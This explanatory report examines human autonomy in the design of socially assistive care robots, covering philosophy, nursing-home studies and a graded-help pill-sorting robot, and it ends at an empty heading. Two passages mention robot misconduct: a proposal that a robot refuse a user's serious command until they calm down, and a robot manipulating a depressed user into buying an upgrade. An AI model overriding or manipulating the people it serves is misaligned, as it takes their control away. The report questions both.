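# Human autonomy as a design principle for socially assistive robots

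## What are these robots, and what is autonomy for someone who is cared for?

A socially assistive robot helps a person mainly through speech, gesture, prompting or company rather than physical work. Designers build them mostly for older adults, people with disabilities, patients in rehabilitation and children. Human autonomy is a person's ability to make decisions about their own life that fit their values, without coercion, and to act on those decisions. Making autonomy a design principle means building the robot around the choices of the person it serves, and giving those choices priority over a care plan or the efficiency of a service.

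One of these robots, a Stretch 4 made by Hello Robot, works in the apartment of a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, who call it Robbie. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes how it rolls from a hallway into the living room several times a day. It prompts Brian Marquis, who is 59, has dementia, and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012, to eat lunch and drink water. One afternoon it asks him whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. He says yes and stands up, and the screen that serves as the robot's face switches to an exercise video.

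Brian's wife, Brenda Marquis, who uses a motorized wheelchair and looks after him, went looking for a robot because the couple could not recruit enough home care. Momotaz Begum, the University of New Hampshire computer scientist whose laboratory runs the pilot, says she is trying to reduce the burden on caregivers. So at least three people have a stake in whether Brian agrees to exercise, but only he has to do it. Brian is the care recipient, the person the robot is there to help, as distinct from family, staff or whoever bought it. If he says yes, the robot starts the video. It is less obvious what the robot should do if he says no. It could return to its charging station, ask again in an hour, offer something shorter or let Brenda know, and each would be a different way of treating his refusal.

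### What counts as a socially assistive robot

*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) defined the field as the overlap of two others. Assistive robotics had mostly meant machines that help through physical contact, such as robotic wheelchairs, robotic arms for people who cannot use their own, and devices that move a stroke patient's limbs. Socially interactive robotics meant machines that interact with people for the sake of the interaction. A socially assistive robot uses social interaction to help people.

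Their example was recovery from stroke. In one effective therapy, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened arm, and never needs to touch it. A robot could do some of that coaching, and would be safer to test and install than a machine that pulls on people's limbs.

The main kinds of socially assistive robots differ in what a person does with them. Reminder robots keep someone to a schedule; the early Pearl project helped older people plan and keep track of theirs. Companion robots, such as the tabletop machine ElliQ, offer conversation or company. Therapy pets are based on research in which animals eased stress and depression. When Begum's laboratory asked focus groups in memory care units what sort of home robot they wanted, many participants preferred something pet-like. Exercise coaches lead stroke patients through arm movements, or heart patients through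 breathing exercises after surgery. Robots for children work as tutors, as partners in therapy for autism, and as storytellers that turn repetitive physical therapy into a game. One machine can belong to several kinds; Robbie, for example, is both a reminder robot and an exercise coach.

Feil-Seifer and Matarić define socially assistive robots partly by their goal, which is to assist people through interaction and achieve "measurable progress" in recovery or learning. They recognized that the robot has to suit the user, the caretaker and the staff, whose needs may conflict, and called this problem "serving many masters". They also recognized that a patient may get a good prompt and still not do the task. They wanted the people already providing care to be able to start, stop and configure the robot, but left open whether the patient could stop it.

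### Robot autonomy and human autonomy

Engineers usually use the word autonomy to mean the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research articles and found that this was the prevailing meaning. In this sense, a robot vacuum has a lot of autonomy, while a robot that a researcher steers from behind a screen has almost none. Of the 500 articles, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and 11 used it only for human autonomy.

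The principle in this report's title comes from the computer scientist Jason Wilson. His paper *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) starts from the worry that the more autonomy a robot has, the less may remain for the person working with it. This can happen when a robot decides by itself when to appear, what to suggest and when to call a nurse, since the care recipient might have made those decisions.

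A robot's autonomy does not necessarily increase or reduce the autonomy of the person it cares for. A patient has less freedom with a remote-controlled robot operated by an insistent nurse than with an autonomous robot that goes away when the patient tells it to. Engineers define a robot's autonomy as independence from its operator, who is usually not the care recipient, so that independence does not show whose wishes the robot follows.

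### Deciding and carrying out

Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean something closer to self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act rather than whether the desires behind the action are really theirs. The entry sets the basic threshold for autonomy low enough for most adults to meet, partly because autonomy serves as a barrier to paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

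People in care often need someone else's help to act on their decisions. Bart Collopy, writing on long-term care in 1988, argued that conflicts over autonomy can arise when people overlook basic distinctions within the concept. His most relevant distinction here is between decisional autonomy, making one's own choices, and executional autonomy, being able to carry them out oneself.

Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, shows why this matters with the case of Mrs. White, an 83-year-old widow who lives alone with two cats, a great deal of clutter and 15 hours of help a week after a broken hip. A nurse suggests more hours, then assisted living, and Mrs. White turns down both. She can clearly make decisions, but it is uncertain how well she can carry them out. In such cases, Maitland writes, families and caregivers often default to safety. Collopy had warned that this can happen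 when helpers misread "physical frailty as cognitive frailty". They are then being paternalistic without noticing, because they believe there was no real decision to override.

Assessing decision-making capacity guards against that mistake. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time, so a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another. When someone cannot give legally valid consent, their agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent), in words or behaviour, still matters. Brian Marquis's diagnosis alone does not determine whether his yes is consent or assent.

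A woman whose hands shake too much to sort her pills into a weekly box may still decide when she takes them. Her decisional autonomy is intact, but her executional autonomy is impaired. Arrieta Valero (2019), in *Autonomies in Interaction*, would divide executional autonomy further into functional autonomy, the ability to perform everyday tasks such as dressing without help, and executive autonomy, the ability to keep to a chosen course over time. The woman lacks the functional autonomy to sort her pills, but she may have plenty of executive autonomy and never miss a dose once the box is full. A neighbour with steady hands and a failing memory can fill the box but may forget to take the pills. A reminder robot could help the neighbour a lot, but it would mostly annoy the woman with the tremor.

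This matters for robots that help only by talking. *Autonomy and Dignity*, by Wilson, Lee and colleagues, describes a robot that uses words and gestures to help a person sort medication but leaves the pills to the person. This design suits someone who loses track of the steps, but hints can't steady a hand. The robot would do more for the woman with the tremor by getting someone to fill the box and leaving the timing to her.

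It also matters for how we interpret a missed dose. Adherence, which older texts call compliance, is how closely a patient follows a prescribed treatment. Arrieta Valero prefers the newer word because it implies a plan that patient and professional agreed on, and puts average adherence to long-term treatment in developed countries at about 50%. Some patients understand the plan and intend to follow it but cannot manage it at home, though clinicians tend to attribute lapses to refusal or misunderstanding. If the woman's eight o'clock pills are still in the bottle at nine, she may have decided to wait, or she may be struggling with the lid. A robot that treats both as non-adherence will nag her when she has chosen to wait and won't offer the help she needs when she can't open the bottle.

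### Willingness and other people

One might conclude that she would be more autonomous if she needed nobody. Two bodies of thought resist this.

Self-determination theory is a psychological account of motivation built on three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Kim and colleagues quote its definition of autonomy as "volition, or a self-endorsement of their actions". Controlled motivation, by contrast, comes from outside pressure, especially the wish to avoid punishment. So autonomy here means acting willingly, not necessarily alone. The woman with the tremor acts autonomously if she gladly hands the sorting to her daughter. She would be more independent but less autonomous if she struggled through it herself because her doctor scolds her for needing help.

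The same idea complicates the exercise question in Durham. A man may say yes because he wants the workout or because he expects the robot to keep asking until he agrees, and his answer would sound the same either way.

Feminist philosophers reached a similar position by objecting to the ideal of the autonomous person as a self-sufficient "self-made man". They developed relational autonomy, the view that people become and stay autonomous through relationships and support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, who says that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships".

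This is close to daily life in nursing homes. *Developing a person-centred care environment* (van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) studied the policies of two Dutch care organisations. It notes that residents with physical impairments can generally decide how they want to live, but that their condition often hinders them in carrying out those decisions. Its definition of autonomy therefore does not require executional autonomy. One of the organisations had replaced the word "autonomy" with "ownership", reasoning that others can limit or override a person's autonomy but that the person always remains the owner of their life. On this view, the daughter who fills the pill box on Sundays helps her mother govern her own life, while an aide who fills it just as well but insists on eight o'clock, because that is when the round happens, takes some of that control away.

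The weaker, causal version of relational theories holds that relationships and social conditions can strengthen or weaken a person's autonomy. The stronger, constitutive version holds that the right conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person in bad enough circumstances does not have it. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) objects that the constitutive version cannot limit paternalism, which is one of the main purposes of the concept. Applied to care, the objection seems right. A resident of a poor nursing home, with few options and few visitors, might not count as autonomous, and the staff could then conclude that she had no autonomy to respect. The causal version avoids this problem because it gives the staff a reason to improve her circumstances but does not excuse ignoring her in the meantime.

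The relational view brings a complication for robot designers, because people sometimes adapt what they want to what they can get. A resident may say she does not care for walks because nobody has ever had time to take her on one. A robot that learns her preferences from her past answers would then stop offering walks. This possibility is a reason for the robot to keep offering them, but not to override her when she declines.

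### Wilson's four parts

Wilson draws on several of these traditions to define human autonomy as the ability to act independently and to decide freely about oneself, including decisions that align with one's values and do not come from coercion or outside pressure. The definition contains four concepts, and the woman with the tremor fares differently on each.

| Part | What Wilson means by it | The woman with the tremor |
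|---|---|---|
| Independence | Having the ability and liberty to do a task | Reduced: she cannot sort the pills |
| Choice | Making rational decisions about one's own condition, in line with self-interest, and carrying them out over time | Intact: she decides when to take them, and does |
| Control | How far a person can control their environment | Depends on whether she can change or silence the reminders |
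| Identity | The narrative, goals, beliefs and desires behind a person's decisions | Shows in her reasons, such as wanting a clear head for a friend's morning visit |

Designers can most directly affect the third row. Wilson cites a project on robots that guide blind people through buildings, in which designers with visual impairments rejected a robot that approaches anyone who seems to need guiding. They wanted to decide for themselves if and when to have help. Robbie instead rolls out and asks. That may well suit a man with dementia who would not think to call it, but it means somebody else has decided when he is asked.

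The definition is weak where Wilson takes "choice" to mean rational decisions in line with self-interest, because this can be used to justify paternalism. A nurse who thinks Mrs. White irrational for staying in her apartment could say that she is not exercising choice at all. The same definition also appeals to a person's values, which captures autonomy better. A man who skips his exercises to sit with his sick wife may be acting on his values even if he is acting against his interest.

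Wilson also concedes that the four parts overlap, by design, and that the lines between them can become vague. He asks whether a person making a choice is exercising independence, exerting control or expressing identity, and it can be all three. He thinks clearer distinctions would help and expects the definition to need revision. If the woman tells the robot to move her reminder from eight to ten, that instruction involves her choice, her control and her identity, and it makes little difference which label we give it.

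The parts of the definition can conflict. Wilson also sketches the Assist architecture, software meant to give only as much help as a person needs to do a task as independently as possible. On a better day the woman might be able to sort the pills herself, slowly and with coaching, but she would rather her daughter did it. To promote her independence, the robot would coach her, but to respect her choice, it would leave her alone. The definition does not rank the two. Self-determination theory and the relational view both favour her choice, since neither treats doing things alone as valuable in itself. But Wilson and colleagues warn that too much assistance can leave a person dependent and making few decisions, and she may care about that more next year than she does today. The robot can tell her about this risk once, and she can still refuse coaching. Refusing is also an exercise of autonomy.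 *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* (2024) counts declining and withdrawing as the negative form of autonomy, and carrying decisions out as the positive form.

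## Why put the person's choices before compliance or efficiency?

When the woman with the tremor turns down the robot's coaching, no one is much worse off, since her daughter fills the pill box anyway. Putting a person's choices first is harder to defend when a man skips the exercises that would help him walk, or a resident wants breakfast two hours after the kitchen has closed. Designers who would still put choice first can argue that it is right, that it works, or that people in care have little freedom left to lose, though each argument has weak points.

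### The moral argument

Competent adults have the right to run their own lives. Mrs. White may stay in her cluttered apartment because it is her home and her body, and she does not have to show that staying will make her healthier or happier. Medical ethics has long included a duty to respect such choices. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, finds this duty in the Belmont Report, the American guidelines on research with human subjects, and in Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics. In this tradition, paternalism is disrespectful even when it benefits the person, because it bypasses their consent.

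The argument for putting the person's choices first does not depend on results. If a trial showed that nagging by a robot speeds recovery, designers would have a reason to tell patients about the trial, but they would still lack permission to have the robot nag patients who had refused it.

Respect for a person's choices has limits. It applies to competent adults, and hardly anyone would say parents are wrong to make a protesting child wear a bicycle helmet, an example Liedo (2024) gives in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*. This respect is also a better ground for refusing things than for demanding them. Mrs. White can turn down extra hours of help, but she can't insist that the nurse come at three in the morning, because the nurse also has a right to run their own life.

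Robots change the balance between choice and efficiency a little. A nursing home has a medication round at eight because it has few nurses, and residents accept the timetable for the nurses' sake. A robot can give a reminder at ten as easily as at eight. If it still follows the eight o'clock round, residents remain restricted even though part of the reason for the restriction has gone.

### Do people keep up what they have chosen?

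The instrumental argument is for people who care mainly about adherence. Self-determination theory predicts that patients keep up a treatment longer when they endorse it than when someone pressures them into it, so a clinic that wants patients to do their exercises should offer them choices about those exercises.

In *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain*, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) pooled 73 experimental studies. The interventions produced small-to-medium improvements in health behaviour, both when they ended and at later follow-up, and small improvements in physical and psychological health when they ended. By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a medium one about half. Behaviour improved more where people's own motivation had grown, but changes in how pressured they felt made no clear difference.

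That evidence is decent support for a style of helping but weaker support for choice in particular, because these interventions usually combine choice with explanations, encouragement and a sympathetic manner.

Someone who values choice only because it raises adherence should abandon it wherever it doesn't. If a stern robot got stroke patients to do more repetitions than a polite one, for example, this instrumental argument would favour the stern robot. The argument can persuade a reluctant hospital manager to offer choices, but without explaining why they should come before compliance or efficiency.

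### The nursing-home experiments

The best-known evidence that choice is good for people in care comes from a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. In 1973, at separate meetings, its administrator told residents of the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and residents of the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. The fourth-floor residents also got some choices to make and a plant to look after, while on the second floor the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

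Langer and Rodin (1976) reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* that the fourth floor improved significantly more than the second in alertness, active participation and general well-being. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second between a week before the meetings and three weeks after them.

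These are modest changes in a small group. The happiness figures cover 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%. The experimenters also assigned whole floors to the two treatments. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, points out that one floor might already have had kinder staff, more sunshine or fitter residents. With only one floor per treatment, statistical analysis cannot separate those differences from the effect of the treatment. The fourth floor also got a speech, some choices and a plant together, so nobody can say which of them mattered. A smaller experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, compared 14 residents who heard a similar message and had real opportunities to exercise control with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group scored higher on perceived competence and self-esteem,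 but it too received the message and the opportunities together, so their effects cannot be separated.

The Connecticut study became famous for its follow-up 18 months later. Rodin and Langer reported that nurses still rated the fourth-floor group more favourably, and that fewer of its residents had died. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, told other psychology teachers in a message that 7 of the 47 residents in the group given responsibility had died (15%), against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group (30%).

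Rodin and Langer first reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. They later published a correction, in which they called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious reading. The correct z-score was 1.73 according to Hall, or 1.74 according to Green, who puts the p-value at about 0.08. Green also ran a more ordinary chi-square test on the counts and got 2.84, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

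Few readers seem to have noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in the trade publication McKnight's.

Hall concludes that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, but a study of 91 people on two floors is too small to show whether it did. Halving the death rate would be extraordinary for any treatment, and without stronger evidence, designers should not promise that choice makes people live longer.

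Richard Schulz ran a cleaner experiment at about the same time, reported in *The effect of control and predictability* (1976). He randomly assigned 40 older people living in an institution, individually, to four groups. One group decided when students visited and for how long, a second knew the schedule in advance but could not change it, a third received visits at random, and the fourth received none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them both did better than the residents with random visits or none. Schulz found no clear advantage of control over predictability.

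This suggests that part of the benefit people attribute to choice may come from knowing what will happen. A robot that always arrives at four o'clock might do a resident nearly as much good as one she can summon. She may still want to be able to summon it, but the argument for letting her do so is then the moral one.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits had stopped and found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed stable. Each group started with only about ten people, so this evidence is also fragile. But it matters for a field that relies largely on pilot studies. A research team that uses a robot to give a lonely man some control over his afternoons, then removes the robot when the grant ends, may leave him worse off than if he had never had it.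 The team should tell him the end date before he agrees to take part, and should plan what will replace the robot.

### Does a more capable robot leave less for the person to decide?

The protective argument is that losing even a few decisions to a robot can matter more for the people these robots serve. Wilson points out that illness and disability have often already narrowed what older and disabled people can do, and that children are still developing the skills to make decisions. An office worker whose phone picks the lunch hour still has plenty of other decisions to make that day, but in a home where staff set the times for meals, baths and bed, the hour for exercise may be one of the last things a resident decides for herself.

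This seems right, but Wilson's premise that greater robot autonomy risks reducing human autonomy is shakier. Formosa rejects the idea that a gain in one must be a loss in the other. He gives the example of Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. If she had to steer a robot by remote control, she would have more control over the robot but less time to read. If the robot can find its own way to the kitchen and avoid the cat, its greater autonomy increases hers, because she is free to do what she wants.

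Sally's robot does physical work, but the point also applies to robots that talk. If a robot reliably keeps track of the time, the neighbour with a failing memory can stop worrying about the pills all morning. Wilson's Assist architecture is another example. The robot has to notice by itself that the person is stuck and then choose a suitable hint. A simpler robot might recite every correct step, which Wilson thinks would leave the user with few choices.

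The risk depends less on how much the robot decides than on which decisions it makes and whether the person can step in. Formosa distinguishes three kinds of design by how much say the person has. In an opt-in design, the robot acts only if the person tells it to. In an opt-out design, it acts unless the person stops it. After a fall, for example, it might call the emergency services unless the person cancels within ten seconds. In a "no way out" design, the person has no say. These distinctions can be less clear in practice, because people tend to go along with whatever an automated system suggests. A robot that started an exercise video after ten seconds of silence would formally be opt-out, but a man who needs fifteen seconds to find his words would effectively have no say in whether it started.

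Formosa argues that people gain autonomy when they hand over minor tasks to make room for things they value more, and lose it when they hand over important decisions, even if they opt in. Suppose a woman asks her robot to decide which of her relatives' calls to put through. Formosa would count that as a loss of control over an important part of her life. But refusing her request would override her choice. The sensible design is to do as she asks and make the arrangement easy to see and cancel.

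Formosa also thinks social robots could strengthen the abilities that autonomy depends on, such as self-respect and trust in one's own judgement. A robot that treats a person's instructions as worth following may help her take them seriously too. The evidence for this is thin. Formosa cites a systematic review that found some signs that social robots reduce agitation, anxiety and loneliness in older adults, but few high-quality studies. But in another experiment he cites, people who felt that a robot had rejected them reported lower self-esteem. People who let a robot make most of their decisions may also get worse at making them.

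The last of Formosa's proposed benefits is more authentic choices, meaning choices that people would endorse on reflection. A robot could lay out the pros and cons of moving to assisted living, or point out a bias in someone's thinking. But it could also steer people by leaving things out, or make them guarded because they feel watched. Formosa suggests that a robot might detect that someone is overcome with emotion while giving a command with serious consequences, and refuse to carry it out until the person has calmed down. That could prevent a terrible mistake, but in a care setting it might also mean that a resident who is furious with the robot cannot get rid of it, even though the fury may be the most authentic part of the instruction.

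Besides these mixed effects, Formosa lists two clear harms. People who depend on a robot become vulnerable to faulty software updates and to a company's pursuit of profit. A robot that tries to manipulate its user, for instance by offering to sell them an upgrade when it detects that they are depressed, also treats them disrespectfully, even if they don't buy it.

### The case for compliance and efficiency

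The case for compliance deserves more attention than it usually gets in this literature. Skipping doses of a blood thinner raises a person's risk of a stroke, and a severe stroke would take away far more of their choices than an insistent reminder does. Someone who cares about a patient's autonomy over the next ten years might therefore want the robot to be firm today. Liedo accepts that interference can sometimes increase later autonomy, as when parents press a reluctant child to learn to read.

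The plan may also be what the person wants. A man who asked for a walking programme so that he can dance at his granddaughter's wedding has already made a choice, and his reluctance to walk on a given day is not obviously a better guide to his values. Treating every "not now" as what he really wants would let him down.

A person's choices are harder to put first when their safety is at risk. In *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) considers a robot that stops someone from leaving a building. If that person cannot make safe decisions alone, letting the robot decide might support their autonomy in one respect but limit their freedom to decide.

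Efficiency matters for carers as well as budgets. An aide who spends an extra hour accommodating one resident takes that hour from another resident or from her own family. Li cites an International Council of Nurses estimate that the world is short of 5.9 million nurses, and adds that many who remain work longer hours in poor conditions. She also argues that academic discussion of autonomy in elderly care concentrates on the people receiving care and overlooks the autonomy of those giving it.

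Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, note that nurses often suffer from stress and burnout, and that abuse of older people is more common where nurses are emotionally exhausted. They argue that if robots took over some tasks, carers might have more time to spend with people face to face.

Felber and colleagues think autonomy is an unreliable guide to when robotic care is acceptable. They would rather judge by social dignity, the sense of worth that depends on how other people treat us. Most of us learn to wash and use the toilet alone, and needing another person there can be humiliating. They therefore expect that people will usually prefer a robot's help with these tasks, while meals and hairdressing should mostly stay with human carers. That is a good reason to develop such robots. But some people would rather have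 a nurse they have known for years. The only way to find out is to ask, and each person still has to decide whether to use a robot.

These considerations are reasons for a robot to explain what a missed dose could do, ask whether something is wrong, and have a way to reach a human. They also limit what a care recipient can demand of a tired aide. They do not show that a competent adult who has understood the risk must take the pill, and what the robot should do if she refuses is a separate question.

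Overriding people does not reliably save work either. Li opens with a 2019 interview in which a caregiver at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, described a robot that a company had brought in to handle residents' urination and defecation. Residents had to lie still in a particular position, and the machine rubbed against their skin. "The job was eventually ours because the robot did not work well," the caregiver said. This robot provided physical care rather than coaching, but in general a machine that people cannot comfortably live with gives the staff one more thing to manage.

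### Liedo's case against paternalistic robots

Liedo takes a firmer line than most, arguing that robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically. She writes about ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and are not dependent on others. The robot would fetch things, lead exercises, place calls to relatives and gather health information. Her argument draws on care ethics, which treats care as a shared activity and people as embedded in relationships.

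She thinks a good robot should expand its user's possibilities for pleasure and health, which she considers objective aims rather than mere preferences. But the pursuit of well-being must always stay subordinate to the user's autonomy. One reason is that ROB-IN's users are adults and should be presumed able to decide for themselves, yet prejudice about age makes people drop that presumption too quickly. She calls this prejudice "masked ageism" when it is well-meaning. Examples include assuming that all older people want help with cooking, and helping them so much that they come to feel helpless.

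Liedo's most interesting reason comes from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger who did the same would be overstepping, even if the stranger were right about the sweets. On this account, paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of relationship, which a robot cannot have. Liedo applies this to a woman who should avoid salt. Her son might have some standing to take the salt off the table, though it's debatable whether he should, but her robot has none, however accurate its information about her blood pressure.

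A robot arguably never acts purely on its own account, since somebody has programmed it. If the son sets it to nag his mother about salt, their relationship might license the nagging, and the robot could be seen as only his tool. Liedo allows a robot to take part in paternalistic acts by humans, which people would then have to judge by the standards for human paternalism. Her rule therefore prevents a robot from overriding people on its own initiative, but it leaves open how far the son may go through the robot. That exception needs narrow limits, because the son can adjust a setting from his office without having to face his mother, as he would if he removed the salt himself.

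The rule is also easier to follow than it looks, because much of what a helpful robot does is not paternalistic. Liedo uses Gerald Dworkin's definition, under which paternalism must interfere with someone's liberty. Telling the woman once how much salt is in the soup does not do that, and neither does reminding her to take her medicine if she has asked for reminders. The rule does not cover users who lose the capacity to decide, and Liedo says they would no longer be suitable users of this kind of robot. That limit is clear enough for a design project but is hard for a family to apply, because capacity can come and go after the robot is already in the home.

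### Freedom beyond the single user

The feminist objection to the ideal of the self-sufficient individual can also be raised against putting choice first, and Wilson's emphasis on independence makes this easier. Liedo partly answers the objection by deriving a strict rule against robot paternalism from a relational view of autonomy. On her view, a user can consult a doctor and rely on a daughter for support while still making the final decision.

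Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, take this criticism further. They think the ethics of these robots has focused too much on one person interacting with one machine, and has therefore relied on too narrow an idea of freedom. Ethicists usually consider whether the robot interferes with what people do and whether it undermines their ability to govern themselves, for example by manipulating them. Pareto and Coeckelbergh add other conditions for freedom.

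Pareto and Coeckelbergh draw on the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped develop and which looks at people's real opportunities. They imagine a care home that introduces robots to help disabled residents dress. The residents must use the robots every morning, at a time that suits the institution. All of them end up dressed, so the robots succeed if success is measured by completed tasks. But the residents never decide whether or when to use the robots, so they haven't gained a real opportunity. An exercise robot that gets every resident through ten arm lifts at nine o'clock would have the same fault.

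Another condition is freedom from domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Suppose a robot stops whenever an old man tells it to, but his daughter can disable that command from her phone, though she never has. On Pettit's view, depending on her goodwill already makes him less free, even if on the usual view he has lost nothing so far. This standard is demanding, since anyone who needs care depends on somebody's goodwill, but designers can still use it. They can at least make sure that nobody can disable the stop command in secret.

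Pareto and Coeckelbergh also worry about effects beyond the household. Technology companies may gain a say in how health services define good care. Robots built only to compensate for what a person cannot do may reinforce the view that disability lies entirely in the person, when some of it lies in the surroundings. A robot that coaches a woman to manage her front steps might distract people from building a ramp. Their examples are mostly hypothetical because many of these robots are still in pilots, but some of the conditions they worry about already exist.

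They warn, for instance, about older people who accept a robot at home because the alternative is nothing. The Marquises are close to this situation, since they took in Robbie because they didn't have enough home care. Dismissing their decision for that reason would be insulting, and taking the robot away would only leave them with less. But their acceptance is little evidence of whether they would choose a robot over a person, and a health service should not cite such decisions as a reason to fund fewer home carers.

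## How can a robot decide how much help to give?

Designers usually try to set the right amount of help through graded assistance, in which the robot gives the least help that lets the person continue and adjusts it as the need changes. If the robot explains every step, it treats a capable person as helpless, but if it only hints, someone who has forgotten why he went into the kitchen may still not remember.

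### Nine levels of help

Robot designers borrowed graded assistance from occupational therapy, which helps people with everyday activities such as dressing, cooking and managing medication. One of the profession's tools is the Performance Assessment of Self-care Skills (PASS). A therapist watches a client do some of its 26 tasks and helps only when the client gets stuck or is about to do something unsafe. The PASS manual ranks this help in nine levels.

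| Level | Kind of help | What it could look like with a pill box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encouragement | Telling the person they are doing well |
| 2 | Non-directive words | Mentioning that something on Tuesday looks wrong |
| 3 | Directive words | Explaining that the green pill goes with breakfast |
| 4 | Gesture | Pointing at the misplaced pill |
| 5 | Rearranging the task or surroundings | Setting out one bottle at a time |
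| 6 | Demonstration | Filling Monday, then letting the person fill Tuesday |
| 7 | Physical guidance | Guiding the person's hand to the right compartment |
| 8 | Physical support | Holding up a shaking arm |
| 9 | Total assistance | Filling the box for them |

In *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018) used these levels to design a robot that helps people sort a week's pills. As the levels rise, in the words of the manual they quote, "the patient assumes less responsibility and the therapist assumes more responsibility". Helping as little as possible can protect people's autonomy, since too much help can leave them dependent. But Wilson and colleagues added that too little help can also reduce autonomy, and that the robot should therefore match its help to what the person can do.

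Their robot uses only levels 1 to 4, because help from level 5 upwards may involve physical contact and they had decided that the robot must never touch the pills or the person. This rules out some help that a robot could give just by talking, such as rearranging the task by suggesting that the person do the vitamins today and leave the rest for tomorrow. It also leaves the robot with nothing more to offer people who need help beyond level 4. The first prototype told them that they seemed to be having great difficulty and should think carefully. This would infuriate the woman with the tremor, who needs level 8 or 9.

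The levels rank how much the therapist takes over, not how controlling the help feels. *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care* describes carers who put medication in a prominent place instead of telling their partner to take it. Placing it there is arguably level 5 on the PASS scale, higher than a spoken instruction, but many people would find it less controlling.

A therapist using the PASS also has a reason to hold back help, because she is trying to find out how much the client can do alone. A helper at home doesn't have this reason, and someone filling a pill box may just want to finish quickly.

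### How the medication-sorting robot chose its help

*Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot* (Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz, 2019) describes a more advanced version for people with Parkinson's disease. A Nao, a humanoid robot about 46 centimetres tall, sits on a table across from the person. A grid between them has a column for each day and rows for morning, noon, evening and bedtime. The person has to sort pretend pills from two bottles into the grid, following the labels and the week's appointments.

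The robot's lower camera counts the pills of each colour in each compartment, while its upper camera tracks whether the person is looking at the grid or at the robot. A speech recogniser detects a few keywords, such as "when", "Monday", "done" and "help". The robot decides whether and how to respond each time a pill moves, the person's gaze shifts or the recogniser detects a keyword.

The robot starts by comparing the grid with the correct arrangement, which the researchers gave it in advance. It notes any misplaced pills and whether the latest move was right. If nothing on the grid has changed for four seconds, it records a hesitation. It also counts how many of the last five events were errors or hesitations.

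A decision tree then sorts the situation into one of nine categories. Five apply when no pill is out of place: the person has finished one medication, finished everything, just made a correct move, stopped before the end, or not started. The other four cover mistakes: a pill on the wrong day, a pill at the wrong time, too many pills, and a pill at the wrong time when the right compartments are already full.

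The category determines what the robot talks about, and sometimes how much it says. After a correct move, for instance, "Ok" is enough. After a mistake, the amount of help depends on the robot's numerical estimate of how much the person needs. The robot chooses the next whole level above that estimate, up to level 4. If the chosen level is higher than the estimate, the estimate rises to match. Each successful action by the person lowers the estimate by 0.1.

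Wilson and colleagues give an example that starts with a need of 1.5.

| What the person does | What the robot does | Need afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a blue pill on Saturday, where it doesn't belong | Level 2: gives a general reminder to check the days | 2.0 |
| Moves it to Friday, which is also wrong | Level 3: suggests taking the blue pills off Friday | 3.0 |
| Takes the pill off Friday | Level 1: says "Ok" | 2.9 |

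Wilson and colleagues raise the estimate in large steps and lower it in tenths because they found in testing that this worked best. But it makes the robot slow to reduce its help. From a need of 3.0, a person would have to make eleven correct moves before the robot answered a new mistake with a general reminder again, and a week's supply of a daily vitamin takes only seven moves. Someone who makes two mistakes early on will therefore get direct instructions for almost any later mistake.

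Human therapists seem to reduce their help sooner. In *Providing Verbal Assistance When Assessing Individuals Living with a Traumatic Brain Injury*, three occupational therapists said they tended to return to vaguer cues once their help had worked, so that clients could regain some control of the task.

The estimate is also partly circular, because help the robot has already given raises it. The person has little direct influence on it. They can say "help", but the recogniser has no keyword for asking the robot to help less, repeat itself or slow down.

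### What students and people with Parkinson's disease thought

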